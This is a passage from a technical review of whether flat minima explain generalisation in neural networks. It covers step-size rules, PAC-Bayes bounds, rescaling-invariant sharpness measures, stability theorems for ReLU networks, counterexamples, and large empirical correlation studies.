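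One of their cross-entropy experiments is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. On CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network, the tolerant searches reached the lowest sharpness and the lowest training loss, but their test accuracy was roughly 5 to 10 percentage points below CDAT's. However, cross-entropy has no floor at 2/K, and its curvature shrinks towards zero as a network becomes more confident, so some of the difference in sharpness may reflect confidence alone.

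### Mini-batch training

Monotone line searches had a good reputation before these full-batch failures because they had worked well with small batches. *Painless Stochastic Gradient* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2019) applied Armijo's test to the loss on the current batch, with good results on several networks. Roulet and colleagues think this success had little to do with the method's original rationale. A step that lowers the loss on one batch tends to be longer than one that lowers the full loss, so the search may land near the edge of stability by accident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker with small batches, as *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) summarises, so it interferes less with the search.

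Results depend strongly on batch size, as they should if this explanation is right. In the 2023 experiments by Roulet and colleagues, a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 trained well with the monotone search at a batch size of 1,024. At 4,096 the sharpness rose and the steps shrank, as with full batches. At 256 the search often picked its maximum step size of 1 and did much worse than a constant step size. CDAT is also sensitive to batch size, because the best σ falls as batches get smaller. With Adam as the base optimiser, CDAT mostly matched or did worse than tuned step sizes.

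*Don't be so Monotone* (Galli, Rauhut and Schmidt, 2023) has the strongest test-accuracy results for a tolerant rule. Its method, PoNoS, starts from a Polyak step on each batch and reduces it with a nonmonotone line search. Galli and colleagues compared PoNoS with the monotone line search from 2019, a Polyak rule, and SGD and Adam with step sizes tuned separately for each problem. PoNoS had the highest test accuracy on all three of their main image-classification tasks, sometimes tied with the monotone search but never with the other methods. A PoNoS update takes about 5/3 as much computation as an SGD update early in training and 4/3 later, but this extra computation is less than that of tuning SGD over several runs. PoNoS took much larger steps in the two tasks where the monotone search was slowest, and they attribute its better generalisation to those larger steps. They did not measure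 sharpness, so the results can't show that flatness was the reason.

The *Flatland* experiments measured both quantities with batches of 256 on the full training sets. The uncapped search kept ResNet-34 at the floor for almost all of training on the house-number photographs and for nearly half of it on CIFAR-100. The cap gave similar or much better training loss and test accuracy, so the trap also occurs with larger datasets and mini-batches. The monotone search raised sharpness less than it had with full batches and performed more like the tolerant ones. CDAT with σ = 2.06 diverged in two of the six comparisons.

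Broader tests give automatic rules no clear advantage. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, compared several methods that remove the base step size, including the Polyak-type method MoMo, on eight tasks covering images, text, speech and graphs. Each method used the same settings on every task. The automatic methods did poorly with the settings recommended in the literature. After a search for better shared settings, the best of them still scored slightly below NadamW, a version of Adam with Nesterov momentum and weight decay, tuned through a similar search. Most of the automatic methods also needed a schedule to raise or lower the step size during training, and the best schedule length varied by task.

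## Theory: does flatness imply good performance on new data?

Limiting sharpness through the step size improves performance on new data only if flatter solutions generalise better. Researchers have proved that they do for some kinds of network, but for others have constructed flat solutions that generalise poorly.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

The most general argument for flat minima comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). It concerns networks with random noise in their weights. Before seeing the training data, one chooses a probability distribution P over the weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, centred on the trained weights. A standard version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

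E[test error] ≤ E[training error] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

Here E is the average over networks with weights drawn from Q, and both errors lie between 0 and 1. The number of training examples is n, and δ is the chance of drawing a training set for which the bound fails. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. It is also the information needed to send weights drawn from Q to someone who knows only P, so the bound is related to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument.

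Let P be a normal distribution around the starting weights w₀ and Q a normal distribution around the trained weights w, both with standard deviation σ for every weight. The divergence is then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ²

A larger σ lowers this term but adds more noise to the network's weights, which usually raises the training error. Noise raises the error less at a flat minimum, so one can choose a larger σ and get a better guarantee. On average, small noise raises the training loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, so the argument favours minima with a low trace rather than a low largest eigenvalue.

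Suppose there are 50,000 training examples, the trained weights are at distance 10 from the starting weights, and the bound should hold with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The logarithm is then only 9.1, and the divergence determines almost all of the square root, which is called the complexity term.

| Noise the weights tolerate, σ | KL(Q‖P) | Complexity term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.22 |
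| 0.01 | 500,000 | 2.2 |

If the network with noise of 0.1 makes 2% errors on the training data, its test error is at most about 24%. With noise of 0.01 the bound is useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. (One must fix σ before seeing the data, but trying 100 values adds only 4.6 to the logarithm.)

The bound depends on distance as much as on flatness. A network at distance 1 that tolerates noise of only 0.01 also gets a complexity term of 0.22. In the experiment by Keskar and colleagues, small-batch solutions were flatter than large-batch ones but lay 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point, so they would need to tolerate 3 to 10 times as much noise to get the same guarantee.

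Tolerating noise of 0.1 is also demanding. In a network with a million weights, that noise moves the weights a total distance of about 100, ten times as far as training moved them in this example. Still, according to Ahmed and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy obtained informative bounds in 2017 for networks trained on MNIST by optimising the bound directly.

A poor bound does not imply poor predictions. In the a·b·x network, the minima at a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function. If training starts close to zero, the second minimum is seven times as far from the start as the first and tolerates a seventh as much noise, so its complexity term is about 50 times as large.

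### What rescaling refutes

Dinh and colleagues used such pairs to criticise the common definitions of flatness. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer rectifier network by α and dividing the second by α scales second derivatives with respect to first-layer weights by 1/α². If one of these derivatives on the Hessian's diagonal is 1, setting α = 0.01 raises it to 10,000, so the largest eigenvalue and the trace are then at least 10,000. One can therefore make any minimum arbitrarily sharp.

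The largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ε fails as a measure of sharpness for a similar reason. Rescaling the layers can shrink the first layer's norm to ε. The ball then contains a point where that layer is zero, so the network's output no longer depends on its input and the loss is high. Counting large eigenvalues has the same problem, because rescaling the layers of a deep network can raise many eigenvalues at once.

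Volume fails as a measure of flatness for a different reason. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of these networks lies in a connected region of nearly constant loss with infinite volume, because the rescaled copies of a minimum extend without limit. All minima are therefore equally flat by this measure. They could not find a similar problem with one measure used by Keskar and colleagues, the largest rise in loss within a random subspace of the weights.

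These theorems show that sharp minima need not generalise badly. They also show that the flatter of two minima doesn't always generalise better, if flatness is measured by the largest eigenvalue, the trace or the largest rise in loss within a ball around the minimum. But they don't show that flat minima can generalise badly. Rescaling can't make the a·b·x network flatter than it is at a = b = 1. In a larger network, a solution that generalises badly may likewise have no rescaled copy as flat as the best solutions.

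The theorems also don't rule out a correlation between flatness and performance on new data among the minima that training reaches, because the stability limit keeps gradient descent from settling at extreme rescalings.

The lower limit on sharpness depends on how one writes the network. Weight normalisation replaces a weight vector w by s·v/‖v‖ and trains the scale s and the vector v separately. Multiplying v by ten leaves the function unchanged and divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. So every minimum, including those that generalise badly, has copies that are as flat as one likes with respect to v.

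### Measures that rescaling cannot change

One reply to this objection is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling leaves unchanged. Adaptive sharpness lets each weight move in proportion to its own size. For small movements it is the largest eigenvalue of

W H W

where H is the Hessian and W is the diagonal matrix with the weights on its diagonal. Suppose a rescaling multiplies the weights by the factors in a diagonal matrix C without changing the function. Then W becomes CW and H becomes C⁻¹HC⁻¹. Diagonal matrices can swap places in a product, so the new value is

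(CW)(C⁻¹HC⁻¹)(CW) = WHW

In the a·b·x network, all four entries of WHW are 1 at every minimum, so adaptive sharpness is always 2. Sharpness measured over the box used by Keskar and colleagues varies between these minima because the box's dimensions depend on the size of each weight plus 1.

Relative flatness has a different motivation. Its theory, according to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026), splits a network into a feature extractor and a final model that turns the features into predictions. If the final model multiplies a feature vector z by weights w, replacing w with w + wA has the same effect as replacing z with z + Az. Flatness in w therefore means that inputs with similar features get similar predictions. This helps on new data if such inputs tend to have the same label, which is an assumption about the features, not the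 loss surface.

For a final layer with one output, relative flatness is ‖w‖² times the trace of that layer's part of the Hessian. In the a·b·x network, this is b² × a² = 1 at every minimum. The same 2026 paper describes a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. In that study, steering networks away from relatively flat solutions significantly delayed generalisation.

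Ahmed and colleagues propose measuring sharpness by the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities shift when the weights change. Rescaling changes G and H by the same factors, which cancel. The same holds for any smooth change of variables that preserves the function. However, their theory assumes that G has an inverse, and Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that rescaling symmetry leaves such a matrix without one, because moving along the valley changes no predictions.

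The a·b·x network has this problem and another one. If its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, then G equals H at every minimum. Neither matrix has an inverse, and leaving out the flat direction makes the measure 1 at every minimum. G and H are also equal in any network that fits its data exactly with squared error. The measure then only counts the directions that affect the predictions on the training data, so it can't separate good fits from bad ones. With cross-entropy, which Ahmed and colleagues use, G and H can differ. In practice they keep only the diagonal entries and add a small constant to each entry of G, and they acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant.

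Making a flatness measure invariant to rescaling removes the rescaling objection, but it doesn't show that a flat solution generalises. Showing that requires a connection between curvature and the function the network computes.

### One input: large steps limit how much a function can bend

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, established such a connection for networks with a single number as input, one hidden layer of rectifier units, and squared error. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces, with a bend where each unit switches on. If gradient descent with step size η can settle at a solution f, then

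∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + R√(2L)

The left side adds up the changes in slope, each multiplied by a weight g that depends on where the change occurs. The inputs lie between −R and R, with R at least 1, and L is the training loss. For an exact fit, the limit is 9.5 at η = 0.1 and 1.5 at η = 0.5, so larger steps force the function to be smoother. The number of units does not appear in the formula.

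This result holds despite the objection of Dinh and colleagues, because rescaling can add curvature but can't remove the part that a change in slope requires. A unit with input weight a and output weight b changes the slope by |ab|, and its contribution to the curvature grows with a² + b², which is never less than 2|ab|. Rescaling leaves |ab| unchanged, so this minimum stays the same.

A function must bend a lot to fit noisy labels exactly. With n evenly spaced inputs and noise of standard deviation σ, the slopes between neighbouring points are of order σn, and the total change in slope is of order σn². The sharpness must be at least of that order. For a given noise level, gradient descent therefore can't settle at an exact fit unless its step size is of order 1/n² or smaller.

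Qiao and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap of stable solutions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the solution also fits the training data at least as well as the true function does, its squared distance from the true function shrinks like n^(−4/5), close to the best rate any method can achieve. These guarantees apply only away from the ends of the data. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 800 times smaller at 0.9 than at 0. A unit that switches on at 0.9 is active for only 5% of the examples, so even a large bend there adds little to the average curvature.

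If the true function bends more than 1/η allows, stable solutions can't follow it, so the theorem does not imply that larger steps are always better. Test error was lowest at an intermediate step size in the paper's experiments and in about half the configurations that Matveev and colleagues tested. The theorem covers every stable solution but does not show that gradient descent reaches one with low training loss.

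### Many inputs: the guarantee weakens

*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to inputs with d coordinates, drawn uniformly from a ball. The generalisation gap of stable solutions still shrinks to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). Ignoring constants, halving the gap then takes at least 45 times as many examples when d = 10, and more than 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 100. For solutions with small weights, such as those weight decay favours, 16 times as many examples are enough in either case.

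This happens because bends near the edge of the data add little to the average curvature. In one dimension, a bend halfway between the centre and the edge counts about an eighth as much as one at the centre, and in ten dimensions it counts about 1/4,096 as much. The surface of a high-dimensional ball also has room for exponentially many separate caps, and a rectifier unit can be active on a single cap that contains very few examples. Such a unit can have large weights while barely affecting the average curvature. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering, because the units break the data into small pieces.

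In one experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units was trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around the stability limit of 2.2 and each unit was active on at most 10% of the examples. The mean squared error was about 1.1, roughly the variance of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, all units stayed active and the error was about 0.06. The two runs differed in both step size and weight decay, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. The first run does show that a solution can satisfy the stability limit and still fit noise, even with only ten inputs.

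### Three outcomes on one task

Small changes in architecture can also decide whether the flattest solutions generalise. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied four two-layer rectifier networks on the same task. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and considered only solutions that fit the training data exactly. They also trained each network on 100 examples with d = 30, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat solutions directly.

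| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did the solution found by SAM generalise? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

If the network has no biases (constants added to each unit's input), every flattest solution has a test error of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof for batch normalisation assumes a specially structured training set, but SAM performed well on training sets without that structure.

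A network with biases can memorise the training examples without becoming less flat. The inputs are corners of a d-dimensional cube, and a hyperplane can separate any corner from all the others. The network can therefore use one hidden unit per training example, with its bias set so that the unit is active only on that example. Such a network fits every training label but outputs zero for every input it has not seen. With d = 30 there are about a billion possible inputs, so the network learns almost nothing about them from 100 examples.

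Another network solves the task perfectly with four units, each responding to one combination of signs for the first two inputs. The two networks are equally flat. For any exact fit, the squared gradient of the output on an example is at least 2√(d + 1), by the same inequality as in the a·b·x network. Both networks reach this lower bound on every example, which gives a trace of about 22.3 when d = 30. Flatness therefore gives no reason to prefer the network that solves the task.

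SAM found a solution that failed to generalise, and its test performance declined late in training. Gradient descent with weight decay found a much sharper solution that generalised far better. With simplified layer normalisation, which divides the hidden layer's outputs by their overall length, the flattest solutions again include some that generalise and some that do not, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to that solution, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it was.

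### Logistic loss: confidence looks like flatness

The guarantee for one-dimensional inputs depends on squared error. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that it fails for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They take n evenly spaced inputs with any labels at all, even random ones, and construct a network that gives every training example the right label with an output of size γ. Its sharpness is at most of order

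(n²γ + 1) e^(−γ)

The factor n² reflects the bending needed to fit the labels, as before. But the curvature of the logistic loss falls exponentially as the network becomes more confident, and this decay eventually outweighs the n² factor. With n = 1,000 and constants ignored, the expression is about 450 at γ = 10 and 0.04 at γ = 20. The solution therefore gets flatter as the network becomes more confident, even if the labels are pure noise.

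This result goes further than that of Dinh and colleagues, who made good solutions sharp by rescaling the network's weights. It shows that changing the network's outputs can make bad solutions arbitrarily flat.

Qiao and Wang also recover guarantees under extra conditions. Solutions with bounded weights can't overfit. Where predictions remain uncertain, the loss still has appreciable curvature, so flatness again limits how much the function can bend. If the solution also already generalises at least weakly, its error in that region shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. Flat solutions can still generalise badly if they are wrongly certain everywhere.

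### A convex problem where the flat minimum fails

Flat minima can generalise poorly even without a neural network. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, construct an example with a convex loss, which has no separate valleys. They define flatness strictly, requiring the loss to be exactly zero throughout a ball of radius ρ around the minimum.

In their problem, each of the n training examples switches on a random half of 2ⁿ coordinates. Apart from one extra coordinate that is always on, the loss depends only on the weights of the coordinates that are switched on, and it is zero as long as the combined length of those weights is at most ρ. With so many coordinates, there is a good chance that at least one stays off in all n examples. A solution can put a weight of 1 on that coordinate without affecting the training loss, and small movements around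 the solution don't affect it either. On new data, the coordinate is on half the time. With ρ = 0.5, the solution's expected test loss is 1/16, although zero is possible.

A sharp minimum of the same problem has zero test loss. It puts a weight of exactly ρ on the coordinate that is always on. This places it at the edge of the flat region, so even a small step outwards raises the loss. The point with all weights at zero is flat and also has zero test loss. The example shows that a flat minimum can fail, but it doesn't show that flat minima are generally worse. It also needs more than 10¹⁵ weights for just 50 examples.

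Seeking flatness does not reliably prevent poor performance on new data. Schliserman and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the worst loss within a given radius, if that radius is somewhat larger than ρ, can converge to a flat minimum that performs poorly on new data. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD have optimal guarantees for this class of problems.

### When a network can single out its examples

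Training curvature can't reflect anything that happens only on other inputs. In the convex problem, it misses a coordinate that no training example uses. In a rectifier network with biases and squared error, whether flatness implies good performance on new data depends largely on how easily one unit can isolate one example. With one-dimensional inputs, a unit is active on everything to one side of a point, so it can isolate only the leftmost or rightmost example. In many dimensions, almost every example is the outermost in some direction, so a unit can isolate almost any of them. This is why the guarantee of Qiao and colleagues is strong in one dimension and weak in many, and why biases matter so much in the task of Wen and colleagues, where the inputs are corners of a cube. A unit without a bias is active on roughly half of all the corners, so it can't isolate one example once there are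 many more examples than input coordinates.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, give a more optimistic result for many dimensions. They assume normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks without biases, and labels that depend on only a few directions in the input. If a network with rectifier units fits the data exactly but its hidden units are nearly unrelated to those directions, its trace is at least of order √n times the smallest possible, even after the most favourable rescaling. They show that solutions within a constant factor of the flattest generalise if a network can represent the true relation almost exactly and the labels have very little noise. For 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units, the noise can be at most of order 0.0006, compared with a signal of order 1.

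This does not contradict the result of Liang and colleagues, who allow substantial noise and consider every solution below the stability limit, not just the flattest. In Vardhan and colleagues' experiments, the flattest solution generalised in most of the cases their theory covers, but not with rectifier units and a single relevant direction.

Vardhan and colleagues attribute the counterexample of Wen and colleagues to its discrete inputs, and state that their own results extend to networks with biases. This appears to be mistaken for rectifier units. A normally distributed input with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10, while other inputs seldom extend beyond 4 in its direction. A unit with a bias can therefore respond to that input alone, just as it can respond to a single corner of the cube in the discrete case. The construction of Wen and colleagues requires only that such units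 exist, so it gives a memorising network that is as flat as any exact fit. The result of Vardhan and colleagues looks safer for units that square their input, because these can't switch off for all but one example. An earlier proof by Ding and colleagues covers a noiseless version of that case.

Most practical classifiers have biases and many inputs, and use cross-entropy. The positive theorems above don't cover that combination, and the counterexamples show that each of these features can allow flat solutions that perform badly on new data. But a counterexample only proves that such a solution exists. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out whether ordinary training ends up at one.

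## Comparisons across many trained models

A counterexample can show that a flat solution may generalise badly, but not how often training reaches such a solution. To find out, researchers train many networks with different settings, measure the sharpness and test error of each, and check whether the two are correlated. With only a few networks, a correlation may only reflect which setting the researchers varied, so the largest of these studies cover thousands of networks.

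### Kendall's rank correlation

Sharpness can differ between networks by several orders of magnitude, so most of these studies compare rankings instead of raw values. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, looks at every pair of models and asks whether the sharper one also has the higher test error:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (number of pairs)

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A positive τ between sharpness and test error supports the claim that flat minima generalise better. Here is an invented example with four models:

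| Model | Step size | Heavy dropout | Sharpness | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Large | Yes | 10 | 6% |
| B | Large | No | 20 | 5% |
| C | Small | Yes | 30 | 8% |
| D | Small | No | 40 | 7% |

Four of the six pairs agree (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D) and two disagree, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The four pairs that agree each combine different step sizes. In the two that disagree, both models have the same step size and the flatter one does worse.

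### Forty measures on thousands of image classifiers

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large study of this kind. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, step size, dropout, weight decay, depth, width and optimiser. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, stopping when the cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. Repeat runs and a second dataset of house-number photographs brought the total above 10,000 networks.

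They computed about 40 measures for each network and compared them with the generalisation gap. Nearly all the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so the gap was almost the same as the test error.

The most successful measure was a form of sharpness based on how far the weights can move in the worst direction before the training error passes 10%, with each weight moving in proportion to its size. A shorter distance means a sharper solution.

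| Measure | τ over all networks | τ averaged over single-setting changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharpness, worst direction, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness, worst direction, from a PAC-Bayes bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, random directions, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Path norm (combines weights along each route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
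| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on each layer's largest singular value | −0.537 | −0.434 |

A τ of 0.484 means the sharper network had the larger generalisation gap in about 74% of pairs. Some measures with good theoretical support correlated negatively with the gap.

The right-hand column guards against the problem in the four-model example. Jiang and colleagues calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. In the example, τ is 1 when only the step size changes and −1 when only dropout changes, so the average is 0. Jiang and colleagues also calculated that a measure that depended on a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 in the left column but only 0.11 in the right, whereas sharpness scored well in both.

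The best measure did well for depth (0.824), step size (0.762) and weight decay (0.741), and poorly for dropout (0.148). Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their settings, using rules of thumb such as "larger steps generalise better". That rule scored 0.733 when only the step size changed, so measuring sharpness was hardly more informative than knowing the step size. For batch size, the rule of thumb scored 0.652 and sharpness scored 0.570. But sharpness gives a single number that works for several settings at once, including some unrelated to the optimiser.

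### Failures behind a good average

In the four-model example, the average of 0 hides that sharpness always predicts the effect of step size on generalisation correctly and the effect of dropout incorrectly. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object to averaging for this reason in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They think a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction.

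They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect: the step size, width, depth, dataset or number of training examples. They trained each configuration with ten random seeds and paired every network from one configuration with every network from the other, giving 100 pairs per test. They left out tests in which the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from noise. In the remaining tests, they recorded how often each of 24 measures was wrong about which network in a pair generalised better.

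Every measure was wrong for all the seeds in at least one test. For example, a flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes theory predicted the effect of raising the depth setting from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. When only the step size changed, measures based on norms did best, although they had predicted its effect poorly in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks, and most of those trained by Jiang and colleagues used dropout, while those trained by Dziugaite and colleagues did not.

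Judging flatness by its worst case is a very demanding standard. Even if flatness were one of several real influences on test error, it would fail any test in which a stronger influence worked the other way. These results therefore count against flatness as a complete explanation of generalisation, but not as a partial one. They also show that a measure with a good average τ can still rank a given pair of networks wrongly.

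### Transformers and fine-tuned models

Both these studies used convolutional networks and small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger datasets and transformers. Some of their models had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a new and usually smaller dataset. They compared only models with the same architecture and training set, because otherwise the loss surfaces differ.

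They focused on adaptive sharpness, which does not change when the weights are rescaled, and measured it as the largest rise in loss on groups of 256 training examples. They also repeated each measurement with the models' outputs scaled to a standard size, so that a model could not look flat just because it was confident.

| Models | What varied | τ between sharpness and test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
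| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, step size | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Step size, training length and other settings | No useful prediction |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Step size, SAM, augmentation | 0.30 and −0.36 |
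| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Step size, SAM, augmentation | As low as −0.68 |

The test errors of the 56 vision transformers varied widely, from 21.8% to 37.2%. With standardised outputs, sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or randomly skipped layers from the rest, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Without standardised outputs, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

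CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the fine-tuned versions on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training set. The shifted data were sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, and the sharper models did better on all three. The likely reason is that large fine-tuning steps, which tend to lower sharpness, also overwrite features that CLIP had learned from its much bigger original dataset and that help with unfamiliar images.

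The BERT models differed only in their random seed. They were all trained with the same step size, so it could not create a correlation between sharpness and accuracy. The models were almost equally accurate on test sentences like those in the training set, but their accuracy on one type of trick sentence ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness did not predict which models would do well on the trick sentences.

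One possible objection is that many of the ImageNet models had not fitted their training data closely, so their weights were not at a minimum. For the CIFAR-10 comparison, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, but the correlation did not hold when ResNets with different augmentation were pooled. Among vision transformers, the correlation was weak even when the augmentation was the same, and some models with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness. In both architectures, sharpness fell as the step size rose, and it was more consistently related to step size than to test error.

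They tried twelve definitions of sharpness on these networks, and none worked in every case. A small model suggests why there may be no such definition. It adds up copies of the a·b·x network, one for each input, so the coefficient of input i is aᵢbᵢ. With a suitable scaling and some simplifying assumptions about the data, the average-case sharpness of an exact fit is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values.

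| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The average-case and worst-case measures are both unaffected by rescaling, but they rank these solutions in opposite orders, and deciding which order is right requires knowledge of the task. The average-case measure favours the solution that uses one input, which is a good choice if few inputs matter, while the worst-case measure favours the solution that uses both, which is better if all of them matter.

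### When the step size affects both quantities

Larger steps may lower sharpness and improve generalisation through separate mechanisms, and τ would be the same as if flatness caused the whole improvement. Training more networks makes the estimate of τ more precise, but it doesn't show which explanation is right as long as step size is what makes the networks differ.

Comparing only networks with the same step size η is a limited remedy, because in full-batch training the sharpness usually hovers near 2/η, so fixing η also removes most of the variation in sharpness. Varying other settings may not help either. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation, weight decay all change the amount of noise in SGD, as the step size does. A study that varies all of them may therefore be varying mainly the amount of noise.

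Jiang and colleagues recognised the problem and tested for it statistically. They measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reveals about which has the larger generalisation gap, once up to two of the seven settings are known. The score runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and they took the lowest value over all choices of those settings. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054. A random measure scored at most 0.0004, and the true gap with random errors of about 5 percentage points added scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore carries information about the generalisation gap that no two settings account for.

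This still doesn't show a cause. The test can't hold all seven settings fixed, because then the networks wouldn't differ. At least five settings are therefore always free to influence both quantities. The test also assumes that settings affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the trained network. Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step towards finding causes.

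A more direct approach is to change sharpness in ways that break its usual connection with the step size. Kaur and colleagues did this with VGG-11, an eleven-layer convolutional network without batch normalisation, training each copy on CIFAR-10 to 99% accuracy. With batches of 100, larger steps lowered sharpness and raised test accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. With batches of 5,000, larger steps still lowered sharpness, to roughly 2/η, but test accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain step size. Some small-batch networks were much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar sharpness.

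They then raised the step size and the batch size together, for example from a step size of 0.005 with batches of 100 to 0.025 with batches of 500. The ratio of the two stayed the same, and so did test accuracy, but sharpness fell. Very heavy dropout lowered sharpness and made accuracy worse. SAM also lowered sharpness at every batch size but did not improve accuracy at the largest one.

These experiments are strong evidence that the largest eigenvalue does not explain why larger steps help this network. Test accuracy followed the ratio of step size to batch size rather than the sharpness, and that ratio sets the strength of the noise. The experiments leave open whether some other kind of flatness matters. For instance, the stability theory described earlier limits how much the curvature can vary between examples. When the largest eigenvalue is far below 2/η, that limit depends only on the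 ratio of step size to batch size.

*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) reports another intervention, in a study of grokking (delayed generalisation) on modular-arithmetic tasks. Networks trained with SAM but no weight decay became very flat but continued to memorise the training data. Those trained with weight decay generalised with or without SAM, though SAM made them generalise sooner.

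### Sharper networks that do better

Regularisation methods, such as weight decay and data augmentation, discourage overfitting. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) is an early report that they can improve generalisation without making a network flatter. In its experiments on CIFAR-100, larger batches gave an unregularised network a higher top Hessian eigenvalue, in line with Keskar and colleagues' findings. Regularised versions of the network tended to have even higher eigenvalues, but they generalised better. If good generalisation came from flatness, one would expect the regularised networks to be flatter.

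Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found the same pattern in a much wider range of networks, including ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers. They trained each network with and without regularisation, using the same ten sets of starting weights and the same data order. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm is a sharpness measure built from the product of each weight and its gradient. Higher values of the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness both mean a sharper solution.

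| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regularisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.07 | 60 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The plain network was the flattest and the least accurate. The augmented networks also did better on corrupted images and had more realistic confidence estimates. Sharpness alone was not enough to produce these gains, since weight decay roughly doubled it without changing test accuracy. However, on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, neither weight decay nor SAM raised sharpness when used alone.

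Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects how complex a function the network has learned. They support this with a toy task in which a network separates points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. As they moved the circles closer together, leaving less room for the boundary between the classes, the solutions became sharper, but every network still classified all the test points correctly. Huang and colleagues found sharp minima with tight boundaries in networks deliberately made to perform badly, but the circle task shows that a tight boundary can also be correct.

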